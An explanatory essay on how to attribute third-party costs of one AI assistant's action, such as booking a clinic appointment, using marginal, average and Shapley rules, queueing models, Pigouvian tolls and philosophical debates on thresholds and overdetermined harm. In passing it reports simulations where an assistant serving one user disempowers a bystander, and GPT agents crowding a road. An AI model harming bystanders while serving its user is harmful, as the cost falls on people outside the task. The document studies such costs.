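# Marginal, average and Shapley cost attribution for a single AI-assisted action

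## The question, and four ways cost can depend on volume

Cost attribution is the division of a total cost among the activities that together produced it. The problem arises wherever many people use the same thing, such as a road, an airport or a clinic. It also arises on a small scale with AI assistants, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks for a user, such as sending emails, running queries, fetching web pages and making bookings. Each such action, or request, can impose a small cost on people who had no part in it, and the size of that cost often depends on how many other requests reach the same place. Three well-known rules attribute cost to a single request. The marginal rule charges the request for the difference it makes to the total cost, the average rule charges it an equal share of the total, and the Shapley value averages the difference over every order in which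 the requests could have arrived.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a doctor's appointment through a clinic's online service, and many other assistants use the same service. *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the online scheduling company Zocdoc now lets AI agents search for doctors and book appointments if they register and get the patient's consent. By the company's count, agent traffic on its platform had grown nearly 30-fold since July. Zocdoc's chief executive, who has a commercial interest in the trend, gave a similar pace in *Will AI agents make your business more valuable or more vulnerable?* (Kharraz, 2026), writing that traffic had doubled roughly every ten days since early September. In December Meta's assistant Muse gained access to the same booking system, which covers more than 200,000 healthcare providers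 (Pennic, 2026, *Zocdoc Integrates Real-Time Booking and Deductible Checks into Meta’s Muse*). Hospitals may prefer to keep such traffic out. *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling* (Bruce, 2026) reports the view of Nabile Safdar, Emory Healthcare's chief AI officer, that health systems must either block patients' agents or build their own.

### What one booking costs other people

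The user gets an appointment and the assistant's provider gets a satisfied customer, but other people may lose something. A receptionist may have to check the booking against the clinic's diary, keeping a patient waiting longer on the telephone. Economists call these losses external costs. CE Delft's *Sustainable Transport Infrastructure Charging and Internalisation of Transport Externalities* (2021), a study for the European Commission, defines an external cost as an unintended, uncompensated cost to third parties. Its example is a driver who decides to take the car without considering the damage its exhaust does to other people's health. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies nearly the same definition to the developers, deployers and users of AI systems. For a single request, the external cost is the part that falls on people other than the user and the assistant's provider.

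Compensation affects where the line falls. Kharraz explains that doctors pay Zocdoc a fee for new patients, so a practice that signs up presumably considers a new patient worth both the fee and the paperwork. The paperwork is then an ordinary business expense, whereas the patient waiting on the telephone has made no such agreement.

All of this can happen with a careful assistant. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated grid worlds in which an assistant helps one user while a bystander shares the space. The bystander lost some ability to act in between 27 and 96 percent of the worlds, depending strongly on the assistant's objective and capability. These simulations don't show how often this happens at a clinic, but they do show that serving one person well can be enough to disempower another.

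How much a booking costs strangers will usually depend on how busy the clinic is. Patients in England sent almost 6 million online submissions to their general practices in July 2025, up from 3.4 million a year earlier, according to the British government's announcement *Online GP appointment requests available everywhere from today*. Practices have little freedom to turn the excess away. Since October 2025 they have had to keep their online tools open throughout core hours, and NHS England, which runs the health service, does not support a cap on submissions. A patient who writes during core hours must hear the same day how the practice will handle the matter. Extra requests therefore mean extra work or longer waits elsewhere, unless the practice finds a better way of working. One London surgery, for example, cut its waits from 14 days to 3 after it adopted this approach to online requests.

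A total cost curve describes the dependence on volume. Write C(n) for the total cost to other people when n requests arrive in a day, with C(0) = 0. The three rules then read as follows:

- The marginal cost of a request is C(n) − C(n−1), the cost that would vanish if this one request did not happen.
- The average cost is C(n)/n, an equal share of the total.
- The Shapley value is the cost a request adds to those before it, averaged over all the orders in which the requests could arrive.

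When all requests are alike, the Shapley value equals the average cost, so the comparison below uses only marginal and average cost.

A complete record of who did what would not settle which rule to use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says harm from an agent's action is hard to trace because a web page, a model, a grant of authority and a review process may all have contributed, and it recommends a log that links decisions to actions. At the clinic, such a log would show that 100 requests came in and who sent each one, but not how to divide the total.

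### Four curves with the same total

Suppose the clinic receives 100 identical requests a day, and we measure cost in minutes that other people lose. The four accounts below explain differently how those minutes arise, but all give a total of 100 minutes, an average of one minute per request.

| Curve | C(n), in minutes | Total at 99 requests | Total at 100 requests | Average cost at 100 | Marginal cost at 100 |
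|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | n | 99 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Congestion | n²/100 | 98.01 | 100 | 1 | 1.99 |
| Threshold | 0 up to 80 requests, 100 from the 81st on | 100 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Shared fixed cost | 90 + 0.1n | 99.9 | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |

On the proportional curve, a receptionist spends one minute on each request, whatever the volume, and each request adds a minute to callers' wait. Dropping one request saves one minute, so the marginal cost always equals the average cost.

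Under congestion, each further request raises the cost or delay of all the others. Suppose requests compete for the same popular hours, so that staff spend n/100 minutes on each one when there are n requests. At 100 requests each takes a full minute, and at 99 each takes 0.99 minutes. The hundredth request therefore takes one minute itself and adds 0.01 minutes to each of the other 99, for a total of 1.99 minutes, almost twice the average.

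Road traffic is the familiar case. Maerivoet and De Moor (2008), in *Transportation Planning and Traffic Flow Models*, note that travellers generally try to shorten their own journeys and ignore the effect on everyone else's. Assistants could worsen the crowding if they share a model and so tend to choose alike. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had groups of 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. When one added sentence warned them that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44. Most of the delay fell on the agents, but in a real deployment each agent would act for a user. One request's effect on other people therefore includes its effect on the other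 agents' users, as well as on the patient on the telephone.

The threshold curve describes a clinic with some slack. Staff can absorb 80 requests in quiet moments without taking time from anyone. When the 81st arrives, the manager moves a receptionist from the telephones to the online queue for the rest of the shift, and callers lose 100 minutes in total. The loss is the same whether the day ends on 81 requests or 100. At 100 requests, the receptionist would still move if any one request were removed, so the marginal cost of each request is zero. On a day with exactly 81 requests, removing any one would keep the receptionist on the telephones, so the marginal cost of each would be 100 minutes.

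With a shared fixed cost, someone has to spend 90 minutes reconciling the online diary with the clinic's own records once the day's first request arrives, and every request, including the first, adds six seconds. Nobody does this work on a day with no requests, so the formula applies only from one request upwards. On a day with 100 requests, dropping one saves six seconds but none of the 90 minutes, so its marginal cost is a tenth of the 60-second average.

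### When the marginal cost is above the average, and when below

The marginal cost exceeds the average cost exactly when the request raises the average, because for any n above 1, the inequality C(n) − C(n−1) > C(n)/n rearranges to C(n)/n > C(n−1)/(n−1). On the congestion curve, the hundredth request raises the average from 0.99 to 1. On the threshold and shared fixed cost curves, it lowers the average from about 1.01 to 1, because it spreads a cost that other requests have already triggered. The marginal rule can therefore assign the same booking a higher cost than the average rule does, or a much lower one.

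A clinic manager who knows only that one day's 100 requests had a total cost of 100 minutes can calculate the average cost but cannot tell which of these cases applies. Figures for a second volume would help a great deal. If traffic doubled to 200 requests, the average cost would stay at 1 minute on the proportional curve, rise to 2 under congestion, and fall to 0.5 on the threshold curve and 0.55 on the shared fixed cost curve. The marginal cost would be 3.99 minutes under congestion and would not change on the other three. At the growth rates Zocdoc describes, traffic could double within two weeks, although a single clinic may not grow as fast as the platform.

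Most of these patterns appear in transport economics. CE Delft treats the marginal and average costs of air pollution and climate change as equal, as on the proportional curve. It assumes that the marginal cost of habitat damage is zero, since the harm comes mainly from building the road or railway. Marginal and average costs differ for road congestion, noise and accidents, and the study estimates marginal congestion costs separately for roads near capacity, congested roads and roads over capacity.

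Whether users appear to cover their costs can depend on which costs an analyst counts. In the 28 countries then in the European Union, taxes and charges on high-speed trains in 2016 covered 26 percent of the trains' external and infrastructure costs. When CE Delft left out the fixed costs of infrastructure, coverage rose to 145 percent. Track is an expense of the railway, not an external cost in the strict sense, but the arithmetic is the same as for the clinic's 90 minutes.

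### Why an assistant needs a figure

A driver at a toll booth does not have to estimate the cost their journey imposes on other drivers, because the toll can reflect it. An assistant making a free booking usually has no such price to consult, and there may be no one able to set one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes open environments in which agents from many organisations use public infrastructure without any central authority. Failures there appear at the level of the whole population of agents, which no single organisation's controls cover. The weight given to strangers' costs has to depend, at least partly, on the assistant's own decision or on the policy its developer gives it.

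Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its assistant Claude to behave, explicitly tells Claude to weigh the benefits of an action against its possible harms, including harms to third parties. The considerations it lists include the counterfactual impact of Claude's action, which resembles the marginal cost, and the number of people harmed, which relates more to the total. It leaves the balance to judgment, but warns Claude never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe. A cost estimate that is too high therefore also does damage, because the user loses a useful booking that would barely have increased the harm.

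In the clinic example, the choice of rule can change whether an action is worth taking. Suppose booking online saves the user 1.5 minutes compared with telephoning, and a minute counts the same whoever loses it. The average cost is 1 minute on all four curves, so under the average rule the booking is always worth making. Under congestion, however, its marginal cost is 1.99 minutes, which is more than the user saves. Suppose instead that the assistant checks for an earlier appointment, which is worth half a minute to the user and has the same cost to the clinic as a booking. Under the average rule, the check is not worth making on any curve. Under the marginal rule, it is worth making on the shared fixed cost curve, where other people lose six seconds, and on the threshold curve, where they lose nothing. But if each of the other 99 assistants did the same calculation on that threshold day,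 each would also get zero, and the callers would still lose 100 minutes in total.

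## Marginal cost: the difference this one request makes

The marginal cost of a booking is the total cost when the assistant sends the request minus the total cost of everything that would still have happened if it had not.

The formula C(n) − C(n−1) therefore holds the other n − 1 requests fixed. As the philosopher Derek Parfit put it in *What We Together Do* (1988), when I ask what I should do, what you do is part of the circumstances. The marginal cost is the same whether the clinic's other 99 requests came from assistants or from patients themselves.

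Marginal cost also has to account for how other people respond to the request, because their responses are among its effects. If a booking takes the last evening appointment and three other assistants have to search again, the staff time those searches use is part of the booking's marginal cost. But if another patient's assistant would take the slot at once without this booking, the clinic would handle just as many requests, and dropping the booking would save callers nothing.

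Jacquot, Beaude and colleagues (2017), in *Demand Side Management in the Smart Grid*, included such responses when measuring what one household costs an electricity system. They subtracted the lowest cost of supplying all the other households from the lowest cost of supplying all of them, letting the remaining households reschedule flexible uses such as charging cars. Rescheduling cannot raise the cost of supplying the rest, so the household's figure is at least as high as it would be if the other schedules were fixed. The clinic's curves leave out these responses by assuming that the other requests arrive regardless.

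### How one request slows the others

When requests get in each other's way, the marginal cost has two parts. Write a(n) for the average cost, C(n)/n. Then

C(n) − C(n−1) = n·a(n) − (n−1)·a(n−1) = a(n) + (n−1)·[a(n) − a(n−1)].

The request incurs the average cost and raises that average for each of the n − 1 other requests. On the clinic's congestion curve at 100 requests, the marginal cost is 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99 minutes. When n is large, n − 1 is close to n, so the marginal cost is approximately the average cost plus n times the rise in average cost. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) derives the same expression for a road: t(x) + x·t′(x), where x is the number of vehicles, t(x) is the travel time and t′(x) is the increase in travel time per extra vehicle.

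A driver bears their own travel time t(x), so only x·t′(x) is an external cost. The clinic's curves include only minutes that other people lose, so both parts of the marginal cost are external.

Computer systems that handle requests one after another behave like the road. The simplest model of such a queue, known as M/M/1, has one server that takes requests in order. They arrive at random, at an average of λ a second, and take random (exponentially distributed) times to process, so that a busy server completes an average of μ a second. A request spends 1/(μ − λ) seconds in the system on average, including its own processing. For every second that passes, all the requests together therefore spend λ/(μ − λ) seconds there. The derivative of that total with respect to λ is the marginal cost of a request:

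1/(μ − λ) + λ/(μ − λ)².

The request's own user bears 1/(μ − λ), and everyone else bears λ/(μ − λ)². For a server that can handle 100 requests a second, the figures are as follows:

| Arrivals per second | Seconds the request waits itself | Seconds it adds to others' waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 90 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 |

At 99 arrivals a second, the user waits one second, but the request adds a total of 99 seconds to other people's waits. It takes only a hundredth of a second to process, but it delays everyone who arrives before the server next clears its queue, which can take a long time near capacity. The total delay is equivalent to 9,900 later requests each waiting an extra hundredth of a second. Increasing traffic by 10 percent, from 90 to 99 arrivals a second, multiplies this external delay by 110.

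These figures are averages. *Minimizing the externalities variance in a LCFS-PR M/G/1 queue under various constraints* (2023) defines a customer's externality as the waiting time other customers would save if that customer left, and treats it as a random quantity. A request that arrives just before a lull may delay no other request, even on a busy day.

*Congestion-Aware Adaptive Routing for LLM Classification* (Guo, Jasin and Lin, 2026) applies the formula to language model queries. It considers an organisation that sorts incoming jobs, for example by checking whether prompts are safe, and can consult several models before deciding. The price of each query is its fee plus the cost of the time it spends in the system and of the delay it causes other jobs. In one set of simulations, accounting for congestion cut total costs by 5.8 percent on average, and by up to 24 percent, compared with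 a policy that counted processing time but ignored queues. The same formula holds when a server divides its capacity equally among simultaneous requests, which is closer to how model servers work. The organisation in this setting bears all the delays itself, which gives it a reason to count them that an assistant sharing a server with strangers does not have.

### Pigou's toll

The economist Arthur Pigou proposed solving this problem by charging each user the cost they impose on others. His book *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) contains only a few lines on pricing congested roads, according to *The Transition from Pigou’s Ideas on Road Pricing to Their Application* (2020), but economists from Frank Knight to Milton Friedman took them up. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) sets out the modern version, in which the toll on a road is the marginal cost to society minus the marginal cost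 to the driver, measured at the best flow of traffic. This difference is x·t′(x) in the road formula.

A network with two roads shows how the toll works. The wide road always takes one minute, and the narrow road takes x minutes, where x is the share of drivers on it. Since the narrow road is never slower, everyone takes it, and the journey takes everyone a full minute. If half the drivers took the wide road instead, the narrow one would take half a minute, and the average journey would fall to three quarters of a minute. At that flow, x·t′(x) is half a minute, and a toll worth that much on the narrow road makes the two roads equally attractive exactly when half the drivers use each.

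Beckmann and colleagues showed in 1956 that, with such tolls across a whole network, drivers who each minimise their own time plus tolls can settle into the flow that minimises total travel time. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* gives a short proof. Without tolls, drivers settle into the flow that minimises the sum, over all roads, of the area under the curve t between zero and x. Adding the toll x·t′(x) to the curve changes that area to x·t(x), the total time that all drivers spend on the road, so the drivers' selfish choices now minimise the total across the network.

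How much time a toll can save depends on how travel time rises with traffic. If it rises in a straight line, drivers without tolls spend at most a third more time in total than necessary, as on the two roads. If it rises sharply near capacity, as in the queue, the textbook gives no upper limit.

Tolls can also affect whether people travel at all, a choice closer to an assistant's decision whether to send a request. In an example from *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (2026), the values people place on a trip are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each traveller's delay equals the share of people who travel. Without a toll, half of them travel, and the total value of their trips exceeds their total delay by 1/8. With the marginal-cost toll, only the third who value the trip most travel, and this surplus rises to 1/6 if the toll is counted as a transfer rather than a loss.

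An assistant could produce the same result without a toll by sending a request only when it is worth more than the user's own wait plus the delay to others. But it would have to use the delay to others at the best volume of requests, which may differ from the delay at today's volume. In the same example, the external cost is 1/2 when half the people travel. If everyone used that figure, only a quarter would travel, and the surplus would be 5/32, slightly below the maximum.

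A toll based on the wrong forecast also fails to minimize the average journey time. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* uses the example of a planner who expects only a quarter of the usual traffic on the two-road network and sets the toll at a quarter of a minute. If the usual traffic then turns up, three quarters of the drivers take the narrow road, and the average journey takes about 0.81 minutes instead of 0.75.

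Compulsory tolls are often unpopular. Li, Skopalik and Uetz (2026), in *Selfish routing games with priority lanes*, proved that voluntary fees can also minimise total travel time when delays increase linearly with traffic. In their model, every road has a priority option. Users who pay for it pass first, and everyone else waits behind them. If the fee on each road equals the marginal external cost at the optimal flow, traffic settles into that flow. Users who decline to pay then lose exactly the fee's value in extra waiting time. The fee has to vary from road to road. With one uniform fee, total travel time can still exceed the minimum by almost a third, which is also the worst case with no fee.

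Companies already sell priority for model queries. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) mentions a priority tier on Amazon Bedrock and reserved capacity from Google and Microsoft. According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), such pricing approximates the cost of serving a job plus the delay it causes others. But a company can also charge for speed because customers will pay for it, so the fee may not match the cost of that delay.

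### What the charges add up to

Marginal charges need not add up to the total cost. Other people lose 100 minutes in all three cases, but if the clinic charged each of its 100 requests the marginal cost, the charges would total 100 minutes on the proportional curve, 199 under congestion and 10 with the shared fixed cost.

The congestion charges exceed the total because marginal attribution treats each request as if it were the hundredth. If the requests were removed one at a time, the saving would shrink from 1.99 minutes for the first to 0.01 for the last, and the savings would total 100 minutes. Marginal attribution assigns none of the 90 minutes of reconciling records, a shared fixed cost, to the requests.

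The mismatch does little harm when the aim is to change behaviour. Pigou's toll only has to influence decisions, and whoever collects it can spend the surplus. The mismatch matters more to someone who wants to recover a cost or describe a harm. Adding up the marginal costs under congestion would give a total of 199 lost minutes on a day when people lost 100.

Jacquot and colleagues found that marginal charges would not recover the cost of their electricity system, and proposed scaling every bill by the same factor. For 100 identical requests, scaling makes every charge equal to the average cost of 1 minute. The charges then add up to the total cost, but they no longer reflect what one request adds.

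### Thresholds and overdetermined harm

On the clinic's threshold curve, scaling can't help on a 100-request day because every charge is zero. On an 81-request day, every request is pivotal, meaning the clinic would not have crossed the threshold without it. Each request is charged 100 minutes, so the charges sum to 8,100 minutes for a harm of 100 minutes. With an 82nd request, every charge would be zero.

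The charges can also mislead a group whose members all follow them. Suppose again that each booking saves its user 1.5 minutes. With 81 bookings, users gain 121.5 minutes and callers lose 100, a net gain of 21.5. If one assistant dropped its booking, its user would lose 1.5 minutes and callers would save 100. But if all 81 assistants dropped theirs for that reason, the net gain would fall from 21.5 minutes to zero. The best outcome is 80 bookings, with a net gain of 120 minutes, which requires exactly one assistant to drop out.

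With 100 bookings, the net gain is 50 minutes. No assistant can increase it alone, because dropping one booking loses its user 1.5 minutes and saves no one any time. If twenty assistants each dropped a booking, their users would lose 30 minutes in total but 100 minutes would be saved, which is a block cost of 5 minutes for each of the twenty requests.

The harm on the 100-request day is overdetermined, meaning it would still occur if any single contributor dropped out. In Parfit's best-known example of such harm, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), two gunmen shoot a victim at the same moment. Either shot alone would have been fatal. By the marginal rule, neither gunman did any harm, since the victim would have died anyway.

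### Can an act be wrong as one of a set?

Parfit replied in 1984 that it is a mistake to consider only the effects of one's own act. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (Petersson, 2004) quotes his alternative principle, that an act that harms no one may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. The group responsible is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In the shooting, that group is both gunmen. Parfit thought the principle applied to pollution, congestion, over-fishing and many other everyday harms.

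At the clinic, the smallest such group has 20 members, because 20 fewer requests would keep the receptionist on the telephones. Any 20 of the 100 requests could form that group, so the principle doesn't determine whether a particular booking belongs to it.

The philosopher Frank Jackson objected in 1997 that what Parfit calls a mistake is not one, since an act's effects just are the effects of that particular act. If X holds fire, Y kills the victim anyway, so only the killer changes. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their effects, have no reason to care who the killer is. Jackson also doubted that the case is realistic. A real gunman could never be certain that the other's shot would kill, so by firing, each risks causing a death that would not otherwise have happened. If the two planned the shooting together, each contributed to the death by helping to plan it.

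Ben Eggleston defended Parfit against Jackson in 2000, arguing that a consequentialist can ignore who did the killing when ranking outcomes and still consider it when judging conduct. But in *Does Participation Matter?* (2003), Eggleston found that Parfit gave conflicting answers on whether taking part matters in itself, since Parfit had used rescue cases to reject the idea that each participant is credited with a share of the total. Eggleston notes that American tort law holds each of two people liable for an entire indivisible harm if either one's act alone would have caused it. This rule fits the gunmen better than the clinic, where no single request would be enough to move the receptionist.

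Petersson argues that the pair of shots fails Parfit's own test for harm, which asks whether the victim is worse off than they would otherwise have been. Parfit assumed that without the pair, neither man would have fired, but perhaps one of them still would have, and the victim would have died anyway. Petersson thinks each shot can be wrong because of its causal tendency, meaning that it starts a process that will predictably kill the victim unless the other shot does.

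The same reasoning could apply to the collapse of the cod stock off Newfoundland, which may have been overdetermined. Each crew could then say, perhaps truthfully, that the cod would have disappeared just as fast without it. Each crew is still connected to the collapse because its own fishing tended to bring it about, whether or not the crews belonged to an organised group. At the clinic, a booking might count as contributing because it uses up some of the staff's spare time. But a tendency does not translate into a number of minutes, and Petersson leaves open how to weigh it against an act's other effects.

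Parfit had withdrawn the 1984 reply years before these exchanges. He began a rough, unfinished 1988 draft by admitting that "the mistake was mine". In the draft, an act is objectively right if the agent ought to do it knowing all the relevant facts, and subjectively right if the agent ought to do it given what they have reason to believe. Parfit now held that the gunmen together acted wrongly in the objective sense, but that neither did so individually. In the subjective sense, which is the one that matters for blame, each acted wrongly because he had reason to believe that his shot would do harm. If they had agreed beforehand to shoot, each had also made the killing more likely by agreeing. The actual or expected effects of single acts are enough to explain what was wrong.

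The draft also considers assigning each person a share of the total. Parfit accepts this only where average and marginal effects are the same, and otherwise favours the marginal effect. In one example, many people each pour a pint of water into a cart that will carry it to wounded men in the desert. Someone who finds the cart already full has no reason to add a pint, because it would overflow. Parfit still finds it useful in practice to think about groups, because doing so can help people remember that tiny effects on a great many others add up.

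For thresholds, Parfit's advice depends on whether holding back requires a sacrifice. If it doesn't, and there is the slightest chance that enough others will hold back too, one should hold back, since this cannot make things worse and might make them better. If it does, and there is no such chance, the sacrifice is pointless. By this reasoning, an assistant that knew 99 others would book regardless would be right to book as well. In practice, an assistant may see only its own user's request and a list of free appointments, and it can't be certain whether the day will end at 79 requests, 81 or 100.

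## Expected marginal cost when nobody knows where the threshold lies

An assistant that can't tell how many other requests will arrive can still estimate the difference its own will make. It works out the marginal cost for each possible number of other requests and weights each result by its probability. If P(m) is the probability that other people send m requests, the expected marginal cost is the sum, over every m, of

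P(m) × [C(m+1) − C(m)].

On the clinic's threshold curve, all but one of these terms are zero. Callers lose 100 minutes to the booking if exactly 80 other requests arrive and nothing otherwise, so its expected marginal cost is 100 × P(80) minutes, where P(80) is the probability that the booking is pivotal. Philosophers have debated this kind of probability for decades, mostly using the example of a shopper deciding whether to buy a factory-farmed chicken.

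### One chance in T of causing T

The philosopher Peter Singer claimed in *Animal Liberation* that each new vegetarian reduces the number of animals that farmers breed. Critics objected that losing one customer among millions is too small a change to affect production. In *Utilitarianism and Vegetarianism* (1980), Singer accepted this but argued that production must respond at some point if enough people stop buying. Perhaps there is a threshold at every 10,000 vegetarians, and crossing it saves 100,000 birds a year. A new vegetarian then has one chance in 10,000 of crossing a threshold, and a utilitarian should value that chance as highly as the certainty of saving ten birds. Singer's reasoning applies only if the vegetarian has no idea whether their own decision crosses the threshold.

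Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, worked the argument out in more detail for a butcher who buys chickens by the crate. It has four premises:

1. The butcher orders in blocks, so that every T-th purchase triggers a new order.
2. Each order is for about T chickens, because a butcher who ordered fewer would run out and one who ordered more would have to throw chickens away.
3. The shopper has no information about where the day's total will fall between one trigger and the next, so each of the T possibilities is equally likely.
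4. A 1 in T chance of making T chickens suffer is as bad as the certainty of making one suffer.

The expected effect of buying a chicken is therefore 1/T × T, or one chicken. This is also the average effect, since T purchases lead to T more chickens. The shopper doesn't need to know T, because it cancels out.

Kagan points out that with crates of 25, whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total, as at the clinic, and not on being the 25th buyer. If the total is an exact multiple of 25, every purchase is pivotal, and otherwise none is. A shopper who knows nothing about the total should put the chance that it is a multiple of 25 at 1 in 25.

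### A shirt maker and a chicken factory

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, quotes a version of the argument that Alastair Norcross published in 2004. Norcross imagined 250 million Americans who each eat 25 chickens a year, and an industry that cuts production whenever 10,000 of them give up chicken. Each person who gives up chicken has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 250,000 chickens a year, so the expected saving is 25 chickens a year, the same number that person would have eaten.

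In Budolfson's counterexample, Richard sells paper T-shirts online. The shirts cost very little to make and he doesn't mind waste, so he prints 20,000 at the start of every month, although for many years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 each month. A neighbour burns the rest in a stove. Richard would print 25,000 for the next month only if he sold more than 18,000 in the current one.

A customer who knows all this can be almost sure that buying a shirt will not affect production, because the purchase would have to bring the month's sales to exactly 18,001. The chance of that would have to be 1 in 5,000 for the expected effect to be one extra shirt. Suppose that monthly sales follow a normal distribution with a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500, so that about 95 percent of months fall in the usual range. The expected effect of a purchase is then about 0.00000006 shirts. This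 result depends heavily on how often exceptional months occur. With a standard deviation of 1,000, it would be 0.02 shirts.

The example violates the assumption that every total between two triggers is equally likely. Richard still prints in blocks, and one purchase could still have a large effect, but the customer has good evidence that sales will stop well short of the trigger. The chance of being pivotal is therefore too small for the argument to work here. Richard's indifference to waste is a separate problem, because it undermines Kagan's reason for expecting orders to match sales.

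Budolfson thinks that real supply chains have similar buffers at every stage. For example, wholesalers and supermarkets sell out-of-date meat to makers of dog food. In Budolfson's view, the reliability of the buffers matters more than their size. If shoppers can be sure that there will always be some slack, they can also be sure that a single purchase will almost never affect the farm.

*Hope and Despair at the Kantian Chicken Factory* (Chignell 2020) describes a fast-food company with the same structure. It orders 1,000,000 chickens a month to make just under 20 million sandwiches, at 20 sandwiches to a chicken. If monthly demand falls below 19.9 million, it orders 5,000 fewer chickens for the next month, with a similar threshold every 100,000 sandwiches below that. On average, a sandwich therefore accounts for 5,000/100,000, or a twentieth, of a chicken. But demand has stayed between 19.9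 and 20 million every month for ten years, and the company throws away or donates any surplus. Chignell concludes that the expected effect of one sandwich is nowhere near a twentieth of a chicken.

That is right, but the effect is larger than the example suggests. Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022) calculate in *Counting Your Chickens* that buying 20 of these sandwiches still adds more than 0.08 chickens to expected production. Ten years provides only 120 monthly observations, too few to rule out crossing the threshold next month.

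Whether a reduction of that size matters depends on what is at stake. Norcross points out in *The Impotence of the Causal Impotence Objection* that even a twentieth of a factory chicken's six-week life is more than two days of suffering, which outweighs the pleasure of a meal. The margin is much smaller at the clinic, where a booking saves its user 1.5 minutes and takes about one minute from other people, so an error of a factor of two can reverse the decision.

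Given evidence about demand, a purchase's expected effect can also exceed its average share. Michaelson, in *Act Consequentialism and Inefficacy*, imagines a butcher who orders 25 chickens once 23 have sold, and whose other sales each day match the total of two twelve-sided dice. One more purchase triggers the order only if the other sales total exactly 22, which happens on 3 of the 144 possible rolls, so its expected effect is 3/144 × 25, or about 0.52 chickens. That is about half the effect of killing one chicken, whereas Michaelson concludes that buying a chicken has far less effect than killing one. If each day's buyers instead shared responsibility for any order equally, the expected share would be only 0.04 chickens, because most days have no order.

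### Why the effects of single purchases must add up

Hedden argues in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that buffers move thresholds further apart rather than removing them, which makes a purchase less likely to trigger a change but generally makes the change larger. To know that a purchase will be ineffective, a shopper needs to know roughly where the thresholds are and how many other people will buy. Budolfson supplies both facts in Richard's case, but Hedden doubts that even industry experts know them for chicken.

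Some waste does not change the effect of a purchase. Isaacs and colleagues compare two grocers. One orders as many chickens as it expects to sell next month, and the other orders a thousand more and throws away the surplus. The second grocer orders more, but an extra sale raises expected orders by the same amount at both shops.

The main argument starts from large changes in demand, where there is better evidence. One published estimate implies that if Americans demanded a million more chickens, farmers would produce about 760,000 more. Production rises by less than a million because higher demand raises the price, and some other shoppers then buy less.

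The effect of a million purchases is the effect of the first, plus the effect of the second given the first, and so on. If these effects add up to 760,000, they average 0.76, so they can't all be negligible. If one shopper's purchase has almost no expected effect, some of the others must have a much larger one.

Isaacs and colleagues call their next premise Parity, which says that a typical purchase is not dramatically less effective than the purchases that might follow it. If yours is at least half as effective as each of the other million would be, for example, its expected effect is at least half of 0.76, or 0.38 chickens. In defense of the premise, they point out that a million extra purchases spread across the United States over a week would come to fewer than three per supermarket, while the average supermarket sells meat from more than a thousand chickens a week. Parity would fail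 only if three extra sales in one shop, or extra sales in thousands of distant shops, greatly changed the effect of your purchase, and neither is plausible for an ordinary shopper.

Parity fails for a shop employee who can tell from the store's sales and ordering policy that another sale won't change the next order. It also fails for Richard's customers. The next shirt has almost no expected effect, but if 3,000 extra people bought shirts, the next shirt after those could easily be the 18,001st. Parity is most plausible in a market with many independent sellers whose thresholds differ, because a few extra sales at each won't bring them all to a threshold at the same time.

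The same reasoning counts against Budolfson's point about long supply chains. Suppose each change in a shop's orders has only a one-in-ten chance of reaching the wholesaler. This reduces the expected effect of one purchase by 90 percent, but it reduces the effect of a million purchases by the same proportion. Since large changes in demand do reach the farms, the chain can't be losing nearly all of the small ones.

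In *Against Inefficacy Objections*, McMullen and Halteman (2018) estimate the size of the threshold for American poultry. A large farm raises about 329,000 chickens a year, or roughly 900 a day. If a distributor's smallest adjustment is to delay a delivery of young birds by one day, a shopper has about a 1 in 900 chance of affecting 900 chickens. McMullen and Halteman add that purchases away from the threshold also matter, because a chicken left unsold today stays in stock and can postpone a later order.

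Surplus does not always carry over. Budolfson stipulates that Richard's shirts fall apart after a month, and Chignell's company disposes of its surplus. A clinic also cannot store a receptionist's spare minutes, so if 79 requests arrive on Monday, the capacity left unused that day is not available on Tuesday.

### How uncertainty smooths out a threshold

Isaacs and colleagues have a second argument, which does not need Parity. Suppose production rises in large, irregular jumps, and you know only that Americans will eat between 9 and 10 billion chickens this year, with every total equally likely. Your purchase is then equally likely to be any of the billion steps in that range, so its expected effect is the total rise in production over the range divided by a billion, however irregular the jumps are.

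A real forecast has a peak, so the average over the range is only an approximation. Isaacs and colleagues prove a lower bound that applies if higher consumption never reduces expected production:

E₁ ≥ E_N/N − b·t.

Here E₁ is the expected effect of one purchase and E_N is the expected effect of N purchases. b limits the size of the jumps, since N extra purchases can never add more than b × N chickens. t is the "tightness" of the forecast. For a forecast with a single peak, this is the probability that the total lies in the most likely run of N consecutive numbers. Tightness is near 0 for a vague forecast and near 1 for a very precise one.

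The paper illustrates the bound with a forecast of 9.6 billion chickens and a standard deviation of 10 million. For N = 1 million, the tightness is 0.04, so with b = 2 a purchase has an expected effect of at least 0.76 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.68 chickens. A less confident shopper would get a higher bound.

The bound is useless when the forecast is precise compared with the distance between thresholds, which is why the argument doesn't apply to Chignell's company. For the expected effect to be below 0.001 chickens, a customer has to be more than 99 percent sure that the month's sandwiches will use between 996,000 and 999,000 chickens, safely inside the band where orders stay the same. Isaacs and colleagues think nobody could be that sure about national demand.

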